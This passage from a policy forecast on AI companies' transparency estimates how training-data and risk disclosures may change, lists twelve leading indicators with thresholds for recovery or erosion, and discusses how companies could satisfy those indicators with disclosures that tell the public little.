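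The likelihood of a fine is also the least certain input. If it were 15%, the total would fall to about 24%, and at 50% the total would rise to 38%. Part of a fine's apparent effect would come from the Commission's determination to enforce the law, which would make both a fine and better summaries more likely. The Commission could also order a company to add the list without fining it, which is the main reason the chance of improvement without a fine is as high as 18%. Even a complete list of websites would not meet the test for input recovery, because it contains none of the four figures.

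### Twelve leading indicators

A useful leading indicator is public, changes before most labs' behaviour does, and has a meaning that people can agree on in advance. The thresholds in the table are judgements.

| Indicator | Source and timing | Points to recovery | Points to erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling in *xAI v. Bonta* | Ninth Circuit; could come at any time | Judges treat summaries as factual commercial speech | xAI wins under strict scrutiny |
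| First EU action on summaries | European Commission; no fixed date | An order to list crawled websites | The Commission accepts summaries without the list |
| Deadline for older models | AI Accountability Lab; 2 August 2027 | Fewer than one in five required summaries missing | More than a third still missing by the end of 2027 |
| Next edition of the Index | Stanford CRFM; irregular | The three labs average 10 or more upstream points | They average under 4, or fewer than seven companies write reports |
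| Reported training computation | Our World in Data; next update due January 2027 | One of the three labs reports a figure for its flagship model | Fewer developers of any kind report figures |
| Days from release to system card | Company websites; every flagship release | Zero days for all three labs for a year | Any delay of more than seven days |
| Share of risk reports with important redactions | Companies and outside reviewers; several times a year | Under a quarter, with the effect on the conclusions explained | Over half, or a lab stops letting reviewers comment |
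| Technical reports from leading open-weight labs | Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and others; every major release | Reports give data size and mixture | Two leading labs release weights with no report |
| Copyright appeals | US appeals courts; 2027 onwards | Training is fair use however the company got the works | Courts hold companies liable for training itself |
| Stock-market filings | US regulator's database; quarterly for listed companies | OpenAI and Anthropic both report research computing costs | Companies merge these costs with other spending |
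| Federal pre-emption | Congress; each session | A national law that keeps public reporting | A law that replaces state rules with private reports |
| Usage studies | Companies, and Partnership on AI's reviews; check yearly | Two labs publish totals as well as percentages | A lab publishes no study for 12 months |

The count of days to system card should start when the public can first use the model, even if the company calls the release experimental. Otherwise a company could improve its record by using that label.

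Federal pre-emption could have the largest effect on risk disclosure. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, according to CSIS. If Congress did this and required only private reports, the chance that risk disclosure erodes by 2031 should rise from 15% to about 35%. A computation figure from any of the three labs would matter most for the input forecast. It would be the first reversal in more than three years and should raise the chance of a recovery in input disclosure from 12% to about 30%. A good score in the next Index should change that estimate much less, because labs could earn most of the extra points from summaries they already publish for the EU.

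### Indicators that companies could meet with empty disclosures

A company can do well on several of these indicators without telling the public anything useful. It could publish a thin system card on release day and score zero days of delay. It could also avoid visible redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the public report, which would be worse for readers than blacking it out. A filing can list dozens of risks without giving the likelihood of any, and a usage study can give percentages for categories the company chose.

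Meeting the August 2027 deadline is also a weak sign by itself. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that reviewers judged four of the first five summaries to have clearly met the law's standard. Publishers still could not use the summaries found by August to check whether a developer had crawled their websites. Companies can also earn some Index points without having the relevant information.

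Published safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because a company can meet a duty to publish one while lowering its standards. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that an outside review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. Spotting such changes requires comparing each framework with the previous version.

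Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, suggest asking who will use a disclosure and what decision it will inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it. Their example is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which described a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali and weapons-guidance software developed in Yemen. Security teams and other AI companies can use the report to look for similar activity on their own systems.

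Some disclosures are harder to fake because outsiders can compare them with other evidence. Website owners could check a list of crawled domains against their own server records. Researchers could compare the computation a company reports with its chip purchases and spending. Incident counts are easier to manipulate because a company can lower them by narrowing its definition of an incident. The definition therefore has to stay the same from year to year.
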